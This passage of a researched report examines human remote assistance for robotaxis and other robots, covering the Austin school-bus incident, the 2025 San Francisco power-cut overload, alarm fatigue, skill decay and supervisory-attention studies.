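Markey also asked about every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional reported none, Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, and Tesla did not answer the question in its letter. Nobody outside the companies can therefore calculate how often agents answer wrongly, how long an agent goes between rare requests of the same kind, or how often Tesla's operators drive.

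### The school bus in Austin

One wrong answer is public. At about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of a five-lane road in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The weather was clear and it was daylight. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence, based on video:

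1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a request to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

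Passing the bus was illegal under Texas law, but there was no crash. Austin's school district had reported several earlier cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses, and Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars for a software update a month before this one. This time the software stopped the car correctly, and the car moved off after a remote assistant gave the wrong answer.

The event is a good test of the companies' argument because most of what they promise was in place. The car detected that it needed help and waited safely. The agent did not have to steer or notice a problem unprompted. The remaining safeguard was the car's ability to reject bad advice, and it did not reject the agent's answer. Markey's office argues that the event casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

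A car can reject a bad path much more easily than a wrong answer to a factual question. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors detect the cyclist. But when the car requests a fact because its software is uncertain, it has no such independent check on the answer. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software calculates an 80 per cent chance that a bus's signals are on and assumes agents are right 99 times in 100. If an agent answers "No", the software lowers that chance to about 4 per cent. If agents are actually right only nine times in ten on this kind of question, the chance should be about 31 per cent. A car can therefore follow bad advice even when its own reading was correct, particularly if the software overestimates how reliable agents are. Waymo has not published how its software weighs an answer. Where a mistake could put a child in danger, Waymo could have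 the car wait for a second agent whenever the first one's answer contradicts the car's own reading.

Nobody has established why the agent answered "No". The NTSB is still investigating, and on 7 September 2026 its page on the event had only the preliminary account from March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months and warned against guessing the root cause before then. Koopman's later *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* summarised the preliminary account as describing an operator's mistake that contributed to the event. This summary goes a little further than the NTSB, which has recorded the answer and what the car did next but has not yet assigned a cause.

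Markey's office suggested that the agent might have had no US driving licence, or might have received outdated pictures because of a slow connection. The first is unlikely, since the agents with foreign licences work in the Philippines and this one was in Michigan. An ordinary delay is also a poor explanation, because Waymo's typical delay to its American centres is 150 milliseconds and the bus was stationary long enough for several vehicles to pass it. The picture could still have been frozen or blurred.

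Several other explanations are possible. The agent may have seen traffic flowing past the bus and concluded that it was not loading. If most of the buses in the cars' queries have their signals off, he may have come to expect the answer "No", as people searching for rare targets do. He may have pressed the wrong key, like the participants in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment. The query also combined two questions, so his answer does not show whether he misjudged the signals or did not recognise the vehicle as a school bus. Each explanation would need a different remedy, such as a clearer picture or a better-worded question. The event shows that on-call advice can fail, but it is not evidence that the agent's vigilance had dropped or his skill had declined. The drivers of five other vehicles passed the same bus with a direct view of it, though some may have seen the signals and ignored them.

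### What assistance keeps in practice

The table shows how much practice each company's operators get in normal work at the tasks a hard intervention might require. The comparison is a judgement based on the companies' descriptions, since neither has published how often its operators do each task.

| Task | Waymo's agents | Tesla's operators |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a scene | Regularly | Regularly |
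| Choosing a path round an obstacle | Regularly, if certified for it | When a car needs a new path |
| Working out what has gone wrong | Partly, as the request may name the problem | Partly, for the same reason |
| Noticing a problem that the car has not reported | No | No |
| Controlling speed | No | Only as a last resort, up to 10 mph |
| Steering by delayed video | No | Only as a last resort |

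The third row may matter most, because Casner's airline pilots had more trouble working out what was wrong than handling the aircraft. The request in Austin had already narrowed the problem to a yes-or-no question about a bus. Agents who answer such questions for months get plenty of practice at checking details but little at deciding which ones matter. They would need that skill if a car's request mentioned a traffic cone when the real problem was a downed power line.

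As the software improves, agents can lose practice even in the skills that assistance uses. Motional told Markey that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026, better lane changing and avoidance had cut that share to about 6 per cent. Unless the total number of interactions had grown fifteenfold, Motional's agents were helping cars round obstacles less often than in 2022. An agent can therefore stay busy and still lose practice at each type of request that the software becomes able to handle.

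Companies can replace some of this practice with training. Waymo trains agents on recordings of real events. May Mobility reviews its agents' interactions and builds training simulations of those that an agent could have handled better. These simulations give agents practice on real mistakes, but not on types of request that have become so rare that no one has mishandled one recently.

Another approach is to make the rare task so simple that it needs little skill, as Waymo does with its 2 mph tool. Nobody had used the tool on the road, so agents had experience with it only from training. But its speed and steering angles are fixed, so agents mainly have to judge whether the car can move safely, and they judge scenes every day. At 2 mph, the car travels less than half a metre during a half-second delay.

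### Novices and experts giving directions

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, found that experience makes a difference even when the operator only suggests a path. They had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four sets of tunnels. Each person could intervene once per mission, by placing a marker on the map for the robot to drive to. They directed the robot without driving it, as a remote assistant does, but unlike Waymo's agents they had to monitor it and decide for themselves when to step in.

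The researchers classed 11 participants as novices, 11 as intermediate and 5 as experienced. They then ran the simulation forward from each intervention to see how much of the tunnels the robot would explore. Novices stepped in earlier than the others, often before the robot had had time to free itself. The robot did no better with their help than alone, but it explored more after help from the other two groups. Experienced people tended to point the robot away from the trouble, while in one mission novices and intermediates sent it into a narrow tunnel where it was likely to struggle. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, close to the experienced group's 6.8 and well above the intermediates' 4.2. Eight people did not give a rating.

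In another mission, the robot did better alone than with human help. Its one serious error came near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The robot was still moving, so there was no obvious sign of trouble. Novices in particular waited for obvious signs, such as a robot stuck against a wall.

Most participants, especially the novices, said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. This preference favours Waymo's arrangement, but Jiang and colleagues did not test whether people gave better directions when the robot asked for them. The robot also would not have asked for help if it had taken the wrong tunnel without detecting its mistake.

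The differences between the groups are also less certain than the published statistics suggest. The analysis treats the 108 missions as if each had a different operator, although each person did four, and the experienced group had only five members. "Experienced" meant familiar with the simulator or with robotics, so the study does not show what happens to an expert after months without intervening. It does suggest that giving useful directions is a skill, which an operator could lose like any other.

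### Learning to drive through a screen

The driving skills that remote assistance leaves unused take many hours to learn. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) reports on 25 trainees in Las Vegas who were learning to drive real cars remotely for Vay, a car-sharing company. Hans works for Vay, which supported the research. The trainees sat at a desk with a steering wheel, pedals and three screens, and drove by day, in dry weather, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph. A safety driver in the car could override them.

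The trainees drove 14,292 km between August 2023 and December 2024. Safety drivers stepped in 183 times, or about once every 78 km, because a trainee had made a mistake or failed to react. The rate fell steeply over a trainee's first 400 km and levelled off at around 500 km, which took about 24 hours of driving at the trainees' average speeds. In the largest group of interventions, 104 in all, the trainee had committed a minor violation, such as not stopping at a stop sign, or had made other road users react without causing an emergency. Only two interventions involved a significant chance of damage to the car.

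Some of the improvement may have come from weaker trainees leaving early, which would have improved the average even if nobody had learned anything. The total distances were enough for about 21 people to complete the first 200 km, but only about 16 to complete the stretch from 500 to 800 km, so some trainees had evidently not reached that stage. This is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because 17 of the 19 drivers who answered a questionnaire said that experience had changed how they drove.

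Braking was the hardest part, and 11 of the 19 drivers described it as a challenge because they could not feel the car slowing down and struggled to judge distance and speed on a screen. Tsibliev had much the same difficulty at Mir. More experienced drivers had worked out techniques, such as lifting off the accelerator before they thought they needed to brake, or lining up a box on the screen with the stop line. One driver with more than 3,000 km of experience said that timing the brakes was now "second nature".

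Hans and Adamy write in their summary that experience led to less harsh acceleration. In their detailed results, however, the more experienced drivers made more high-acceleration manoeuvres, although their most extreme values were lower. They suggested that these drivers might control the car better and be less uncertain, and so carry out brisk manoeuvres more precisely.

Tesla limits its remote operators to 10 mph, which keeps them below the speed at which most of Vay's late braking occurred. When Vay's drivers braked harshly because they were late in stopping for a sign or a red light, they had been travelling faster than 12 mph in 89 per cent of cases. The limit also reduces the effect of delay. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car covers 4.7 metres at 35 mph but only 1.3 metres at 10 mph, which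 is still enough to hit a pedestrian standing close to the bumper. Tesla was the only one of the seven companies that said its operators may drive a car directly, but it did not tell Markey how long its own delay is.

Tesla's 10 mph limit on remote driving probably protects people more than practice on the job could, because operators take direct control only as a last resort and so get very little practice. If each use of direct control moved a car 100 metres, an operator would need 5,000 of them to cover the 500 km over which Vay's trainees improved. He may need far less, because driving straight out of a junction at 10 mph is easier than driving across Las Vegas, but most of the practice he does need has to come from training. Tesla says its operators train in the classroom and behind the wheel and then rehearse real-world cases in simulation, but it does not say how many hours they spend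 driving remotely. Driving an ordinary car would not teach them to brake without feeling the car slow down.

The Las Vegas study measured how people acquired this skill but did not measure how quickly they would lose it. Vay could do so fairly easily, since its cars already record harsh braking. It could compare each driver's last day before a month's leave with the first day back, with a safety driver in the car on both days.

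## The San Francisco power cut of 2025: too many help requests

Even alert, well-practised agents can't help if too many cars send requests at once. This happened on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions to wait for answers from remote agents.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes it also sends an agent a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for an answer. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

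The table combines two accounts filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. One is by Waymo (2026), and the other is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 pm | Some traffic signals have already gone dark |
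| 2.20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins returning cars to depots because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5.14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5.32 pm | Firefighters set out for a burning building, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
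| 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports to the city about stopped cars reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. That is about two per car, though some reports mistook the figure for the number of cars. In more than 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo says the count includes cars held up by ordinary traffic. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every stoppage event had happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no such stop.

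Waymo at first withheld the number of stops. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative told the commission on 9 January only that there had been a "small number of instances" of cars obstructing emergency vehicles. Waymo released the totals three weeks later, but has still not published how many help requests its cars sent or how long they waited for answers.

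The city identified 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle waited 41 minutes. The city says emergency workers moved at least four cars, while Waymo knows of two. Both figures may be too low, because city staff put emergency duties ahead of keeping records.

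Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on it, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo said at a city hearing in March that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed answers on the hotline. The people who knew which cars were blocking ambulances therefore had trouble telling Waymo. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

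Overload at 5 pm does not explain why the car blocked firefighters at 2.20 pm. Waymo says its fleet was having no notable difficulty with dark traffic lights at that time. But the city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told the hearing that problems had begun "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. The car may have stopped for a different reason, or the trouble may have started earlier than Waymo's account suggests.

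In an interview with Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman called the event a failure of operational management, not of software. Waymo did keep carrying passengers for almost an hour after requests surged, but its software was also designed to make cars wait in traffic for an answer. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as a safe state when a car cannot continue. He had written earlier that he did not know what Waymo's cars did while they waited for help.

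### How the queue overflowed

A company can staff for ordinary demand because unrelated requests rarely arrive together. Suppose 800 cars each send one request an hour at random. About 13 arrive in an average minute, and more than 30 arrive in one minute only about once a month. If a power cut gives all the cars the same problem and each sends a request every ten minutes, 80 arrive every minute.

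Even a small excess of requests soon causes long delays. If agents can answer 100 requests a minute and the cars send 110, the queue grows by ten a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes two minutes to reach an agent, long enough for the stop to count as a stoppage event. After an hour, the wait is six minutes. The queue eventually stops growing because a waiting car sends no further requests, but by then much of the fleet is standing still. Stopped cars also hold up other traffic, which can trap more of the company's cars and cause other kinds of requests.

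Waymo has not said how many agents were working at 5 pm on the day of the power cut or how long each confirmation took them, so outsiders cannot calculate how far demand exceeded capacity.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

The delays in San Francisco are evidence of overload, and no report suggests that agents had stopped taking requests seriously. Alarm fatigue is a separate problem, in which people respond slowly or not at all because most earlier alarms needed no action. It may build up over weeks of mostly needless requests and could affect an agent with only one request to answer, whereas overload can develop within minutes and ends when the queue clears. Hiring more agents would relieve overload but would not reduce the proportion of requests that are needless.

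Hospitals provide much of the evidence on alarm fatigue, because bedside monitors sound an alarm whenever a patient's pulse, breathing or blood oxygen crosses a set limit. Paine and colleagues (2016) reviewed 32 studies and found that the share of alarms requiring action ranged from less than 1 per cent to 36 per cent. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and found that 87 per cent of alarms in intensive care and 99 per cent on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had been exposed to more needless ones in the previous two hours.

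That result suggests the effect can begin within a single shift. It could also reflect workload, since a nurse whose patients set off many alarms may be busy at another bed. Sometimes a nurse can tell from across the room that an alarm doesn't matter, in which case a slow response is sensible.

Hospitals can remove many needless alarms. Whalen and colleagues (2014) changed the default settings of heart monitors on a ward at Boston Medical Center, and audible alarms fell by 89 per cent. The study compared one ward before and after the change, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. A short delay before an alarm sounds prevents alarms that would have stopped by themselves, but it also postpones real ones. Paine and colleagues considered such delays and wider alarm limits promising but unproven, and they wanted better studies of possible harm.

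A laboratory experiment isolates the effect of needless alarms more clearly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students do a demanding task while alarms sounded, and 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were true. For about nine in ten students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true. Most of the others responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

Matching the response rate to the alarms' reliability is rarely the best policy. If a quarter of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random quarter of them makes the right choice 62.5 per cent of the time, but would be right 75 per cent of the time by ignoring them all. If missing a true alarm is much worse than checking a false one, the person should respond to every alarm.

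### When one request in eleven matters

A robot can be good at detecting when it needs help and still send mostly needless requests. Suppose that 1 per cent of the situations it meets need a human. The robot sends a request in 95 per cent of those situations and in 10 per cent of the rest. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a request really needs a human is

(0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 0.09

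Of 10,000 situations, 100 need a human, and the robot requests help in 95 of them. It also sends 990 requests in the other 9,900. Only 95 of its 1,085 requests, or about one in eleven, come from situations that need a human.

Improving a robot's driving can increase the share of its help requests that are unnecessary. If only 0.1 per cent of situations need a human, and the robot is no better at judging which ones, fewer than 1 per cent of its requests are necessary. Engineers therefore have to improve the robot's judgement of when to ask for help as well as its driving.

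A remote agent is less likely than a nurse to ignore a request, because the software assigns it to him and logs his answer. He is more likely to answer it without looking closely. If he properly examined a random 9 per cent of requests and approved the rest, he would examine only about nine of the 95 that mattered.

Waymo's requests may be needless in a different way. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that the car resolves the "vast majority" of them before an agent answers. If agents often see a request disappear while they are still studying it, they may learn that most problems go away if they wait. They may also conclude that their answers seldom matter, which could make them less careful when a car does act on one.

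The same practice could instead make agents more careful, depending on which requests they see. If the robot in the example withdraws 900 of its 990 needless requests before anyone opens them, agents see 185 requests, and just over half of them matter. Waymo also gives its agents reasons to stay attentive. It measures their accuracy and handling time, coaches them every month and immediately withdraws their certification for mistakes.

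Waymo has not published how many requests disappear while an agent is looking at them, or whether agents become slower or less accurate over months in the job. It logs every interaction, so it could compare how new and experienced agents answer similar requests, including some for which a supervisor has already established the right answer. Without such figures, nobody can say whether its agents have alarm fatigue. The wrong answer about a school bus in Austin in January 2026 does not settle the question, because its cause is unknown.

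Cars that sent confirmation requests at dark signals, however, waited for an agent. Waymo has not said how often agents told a car not to go. If they very rarely did, the low-prevalence effect could have made them miss an unsafe crossing.

### Several requests at once

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) tested how people cope when requests arrive together. The 23 participants had two minutes to get simulated automated cars through motorway roadworks, with one to four cars requesting help at once. They tried three ways of directing a car: dragging a path with the mouse, placing points for the car to follow, and choosing one of several paths that the software offered.

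Participants could handle several requests at once, but they performed worse when they did. They resolved the fewest requests by dragging a path, and most preferred to choose from the software's suggestions. Pilot tests had shown that four simultaneous requests were very demanding, although the system allowed seven.

The amount of work per request probably explains part of the difference between the methods. Without zooming out, a participant needed at least ten inputs to get one car through by dragging, seven by placing points and three by choosing a path. For four cars in two minutes, that means at least one input every three seconds when dragging and one every ten seconds when choosing. Waymo's confirmations at dark signals should have taken even less work, so the number of requests that was tolerable in this experiment is a poor guide to how many confirmations an agent can handle.

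The participants were not professional operators, and the simulation had no communication delay. Because every request needed an answer, the experiment shows the effect of overload, not alarm fatigue. Its results also favour a method that gives operators less practice, because choosing between suggested paths does not exercise the skill of drawing one.

Researchers have paid less attention to the gaps between requests. In *NAVI*, a student project at Iowa State University, Chen, Korver and Phillips varied how long an operator waited for the next request and how predictable the wait was. They also tried assigning operators to one area or one type of task. Longer waits made the work feel more mentally demanding and less satisfying, while irregular waits made it feel less demanding. But the pilot test had only two subjects, who said they were still learning the task during the test, so these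 results are little more than ideas to test in a proper experiment.

### Sidewalk delivery robots

Delivery robots ought to be an easier case, because they move slowly and can usually stop without causing a collision. There is very little public evidence about their requests for help. Starship Technologies, one of the largest operators, has said that its robots drive themselves 99 per cent of the time, but this does not give the number of requests. The remaining 1 per cent is 36 seconds in an hour, which could be one difficult recovery or a dozen three-second confirmations. A difficult recovery would give an operator useful practice, while repeated confirmations might teach him to approve requests without thinking.

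A robot waiting for an answer can also block people's way. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, reported that a Starship robot waiting at a crossing had blocked the ramp she needed to get off the road. That robot was waiting to cross, but one queuing for an operator's help could cause the same obstruction. Snow or a failed mobile network could affect a whole fleet of delivery robots at once, as the power cut affected Waymo's cars.

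### Higher thresholds and missed failures

The most direct way to reduce needless requests is to raise the robot's threshold for sending them. The table shows the effect in the earlier example. Only the threshold changes from row to row, and the robot stays equally good at telling the two kinds of situation apart (d′ = 2.93).

| Threshold | Sends a request when needed | Sends one when not needed | Requests per 10,000 situations | Share that matter | Missed failures |
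|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 10% | 1,085 | 9% | 5 |
| Higher | 85% | 2.9% | About 375 | 23% | 15 |
| Much higher | 70% | 0.8% | About 150 | 46% | 30 |

The highest threshold removes 86 per cent of the requests, but the robot misses six times as many failures. An on-call operator cannot catch these because he is not watching. Agents also get less practice. They see 70 real problems instead of 95, and lose hundreds of routine requests that kept them reading street scenes. Losing the routine requests may matter little if agents were approving them at a glance.

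Better information can cut needless requests without this drawback. Waymo can now tell its cars that an area has a power cut, so they send fewer confirmation requests when they meet dark signals there. The change targets the situation that caused the overload and leaves other thresholds unchanged. But according to Waymo, police officers had to direct traffic at some dark junctions, so a car cannot always treat one as a simple four-way stop. A car that proceeds more decisively must also recognise an officer's signals.

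Robotaxis can respond to flooding with too little caution or too much. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service when cars stopped in flooded streets and blocked junctions. The report does not establish whether those cars were waiting for agents.

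### Ranking, grouping and extra staff

Ranking requests by urgency can reduce the harm done by waiting, though it does not shorten the queue. A car blocking an ambulance should not wait behind 200 cars that are merely late. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems, without giving details. Such a system needs information about which cars are in the way, and on the night of the power cut much of that information was held up on the hotline. City officials send companies messages telling them to avoid an emergency scene, and they wanted these to go directly into Waymo's software. Waymo's representative would not commit to this at the hearing.

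Urgency labels could also help with alarm fatigue by showing agents which requests need the most care. But agents might then approve every low-ranked request. A company could check for this by planting a few serious problems among the low-ranked requests.

Grouping similar requests saves agents from reorienting each time. During a power cut, the software could send all the requests from one junction to the same agent. A resident told Fortune that he had seen five Waymo cars crowded at one set of lights. An agent who had already studied that junction for one car could help the other four faster, but if the agent misread the junction, the mistake would affect all five. Grouping requests by the skill they require can slow the response in a surge. If half of Waymo's agents lacked the certificate for dark signals, they could not help with the backlog.

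Extra agents would have shortened the wait in San Francisco if they had been ready in time. Waymo says that it can add agents as demand rises and has improved its staffing for major incidents, but at the hearing it could not say how many people it had added. It has also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. In the earlier example, where the queue grows by ten cars a minute, 100 cars would be waiting if the company acted after ten minutes, compared with 550 if it acted after 55 minutes.

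A company can also reduce the demand for help by taking cars off the road. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its operators are, and that if necessary it will make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more operators or move work to another centre. Withdrawing cars works best early, because they can still need help on the way off the road. After Waymo suspended its service at 5.55 pm, its cars still had to park or drive back to their depots, and the city received the most reports over the next two hours.

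Reserve agents are also prone to skill decay. If they answer requests only in a crisis, they may go months without practice and then start work when the queue is longest and street conditions are most unusual. They would need regular shifts on ordinary requests, or rehearsals of a power cut, to be much use in a real one.

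## Shop and household robots: combining routine teleoperation with fallback duty

Operators who work only in a crisis get little practice between crises. A company could instead have them drive robots through ordinary work and interrupt it when something serious happens. Telexistence, a Tokyo robot maker, relies on people in Manila to take over its shelf-stocking robots dozens of times a shift. 1X, a Californian company, plans to have its staff drive its household robot, NEO, through chores it cannot yet do alone. Neither company set up this work to keep operators alert or in practice, and neither appears to have published measurements of their attention or skill. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people supervised simulated drones for hours.

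### Shelf-stocking robots run from Manila

Telexistence's robots restock shelves from the back rooms of more than 300 convenience stores in Tokyo. About 60 people monitor the robots day and night for Astro Robotics, a Manila company, according to a 2025 report by the news site Rest of World, excerpted in Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*. When a robot drops a can, a worker puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to help recover it.

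Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*, which also draws on Rest of World, says that one operator supervises up to 50 robots, which work by themselves 96 per cent of the time. An operator takes over about 50 times in an eight-hour shift, or roughly every ten minutes, for up to five minutes each time. This adds up to at most about four hours of controlling robots per shift.

These figures cannot all be true of the same shift. If 50 robots worked for eight hours and needed help 4 per cent of the time, they would need 16 hours of help, twice the length of the operator's shift. Perhaps many of the robots are idle for much of the day, or the 4 per cent refers to tasks rather than time. Each operator may also have fewer than 50 robots. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, so 60 people can staff about 12 desks, which gives about 25 robots per operator on duty.

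The operators are supposed to monitor the robots, but nobody can watch 25 camera feeds closely, so they probably rely on the software to flag most failures. When they take over, they control the robot's movements directly. Telexistence says it needed people because some errors are unpredictable and require many different recoveries. It gives the example of a drink that has rolled over inside a display shelf, which was hard to fix with off-the-shelf technology.

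Putting on a headset 50 times a shift may be tiring in itself. Rowel Atienza, a professor of machine learning at the University of the Philippines, told Rest of World that suddenly disconnecting from one's surroundings can be exhausting and could cause accidents. Headsets can also cause nausea, dizziness and eye strain, which sometimes persist after the headset comes off. Another employer, BruntWork, asks in its advertisement *Robot Controllers* for people who can wear a headset for long periods and have no history of high blood pressure, vertigo or migraines. None of this shows how many of the Manila operators become ill or tired.

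### Household sessions with NEO

1X's humanoid robot NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. The Robot Report says NEO will open doors, fetch things and switch off lights by itself from the first day. For a chore it does not know, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee, whom the company calls an expert. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech account, says the expert works in the United States, wears a headset and sees the home through two cameras in the robot's head. The owner has to schedule the session and then let the expert in by voice or phone. 1X uses the sessions to train the robot's software.

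1X (2026) announced full-scale production in April, with the first robots going to its own laboratory and internal home testing. It planned to ship to customers later in the year. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of 2026 as the target. Outsiders therefore know about the sessions mostly from 1X's plans and demonstrations.

| | Telexistence's operators | 1X's experts |
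|---|---|---|
| Robots per person | Up to 50, perhaps nearer 25 on average | One during a session |
| Reason for driving | The robot has failed | The owner has booked a chore |
| Frequency | About 50 times a shift | Not published |
| Duration | Up to five minutes | Not published |
| Shifts | Eight hours, in a service that never closes | Not published |
| Position in 2026 | More than 300 robots in use | In production, with first deliveries planned by the end of the year |

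The expert's job is routine teleoperation with little fallback duty, because a NEO that has trouble between sessions must wait for its owner to let an expert connect. The Manila job combines routine teleoperation with fallback duty, because the robots fail often enough that taking over is routine.

### What routine driving does for an operator

An operator who takes over 50 times a shift is unlikely to forget which movement closes the gripper or how to judge a can's distance from the robot's hand using only cameras. Even occasional use slowed skill decay in Tatel's analysis, and these operators use the controls all day. Controlling the robot should also relieve boredom by giving them something to do.

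Easy tasks may not prepare operators for hard ones. In one of the first tests of NEO by a journalist, the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold a single garment, and it almost fell over while closing a dishwasher. A person wearing a headset controlled all of these movements. Folding a hundred more garments would not have taught that person to keep the robot upright as it leaned on a heavy door. Routine recoveries also give little practice in diagnosis, which Casner's airline pilots found harder than hand-flying, because problems such as a fallen can are obvious.

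Switching between robots also takes time. The operator has to leave the first robot in a safe position, then understand a scene he has not been following. If putting on the headset and understanding the scene takes 20 seconds, he spends about 17 minutes on this in a shift with 50 takeovers. A 20-second delay matters little for a dropped can, but it could be most of the time available if a robot is slowly pulling a shelf over.

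The other drawback is fatigue, because routine work relieves boredom but becomes a strain when there is too much of it. At the upper limit of the published figures, a Manila operator spends half the shift in a headset, and so would be well practised but tired if an emergency occurred in the eighth hour.

### Four quiet hours at MIT

Missy Cummings, the critic of remote driving, ran a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that studied how people behave when they have almost nothing to do as supervisors. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010), her student Christin Hart had people supervise a network of simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The vehicles searched an area, tracked what they found and destroyed hostile targets. Software planned the routes, and the person approved plans, identified targets and chose where to search.

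Hart's summary says that boredom led the operators to spend most of their time distracted. However, *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, a later paper by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues from the same laboratory, reports an average of 44 per cent. The operators gave the task their full attention for 34 per cent of the time, and divided their attention between the task and something else, such as eating, for the rest. Full attention declined over the session.

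People who paid more attention generally performed better. The best performer was distracted for only 10 per cent of the session. The second best, however, was distracted for 45 per cent, slightly more than average, and scored about as well by turning to and from the task in a regular cycle. This suggests that operators can look away and still perform well if they return often enough, but this is one person's result, and the method might have failed if a target had appeared at the wrong moment.

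Hart also found that people tended to keep up a similar level of activity however little the task required, doing much more than was necessary. Those who did more were better at finding and destroying targets, but their activity hindered the software's tracking. An idle operator may therefore interfere with automation that is working well, as the shuttle operator in Singapore did. A company that wants to keep operators busy should give them a robot that needs driving, so that they don't interfere with the others.

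The boredom did not necessarily make people worse at the job. Hart's participants did better in some respects and worse in others than participants in an earlier, busier experiment. Video game experience, which an employer might look for in a robot operator, was associated with poorer results at destroying targets.

Mkrtchyan and colleagues then tried to teach everyone the second-best performer's method. Nine MIT students worked in groups of three for two four-hour sessions on different days. Each student supervised four vehicles, with only six targets to find in four hours. They could have books, laptops, phones and snacks. In one session, a chime like a doorbell sounded in their headphones to draw them back to the screen. It sounded more often at some times than at others so that their attention would rise and fall in a cycle.

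The required tasks took about five minutes of the four hours (2.1 per cent), but the students spent about 35 minutes (14.6 per cent) working the controls. The chimes made no significant difference to their workload, attention or scores, though average scores were slightly lower with the chimes. Some students said the chimes confused them because they were already paying attention when one sounded.

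The experiment was a poor test of the idea, because these students were distracted only 12 per cent of the time. They were less prone to boredom than most people, according to a questionnaire, and each earned $400, with a $250 gift card for the best score. Mkrtchyan and colleagues still suggest that chimes could help people who are easily distracted. They base this on one student, who was distracted for 31 per cent of the session with chimes and whose attention followed their rhythm. He scored above the group's average in that session and below it in the other. But his own score was lower with the chimes, which he heard in his first session, when he had less experience of the task. Reminders to pay attention therefore remain unproven. The chimes also gave the students no extra work, so the result is not evidence against giving operators real robots to drive.

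### The Army's test of a second task

The US Army tested something closer to a side task. In *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020), 22 soldiers, not specifically drone operators, spent four hours in a drone simulator on each of two days. They watched a map and pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when a threat appeared. They had four events a minute for two hours and 19 a minute for the other two, with a 15-minute break between.

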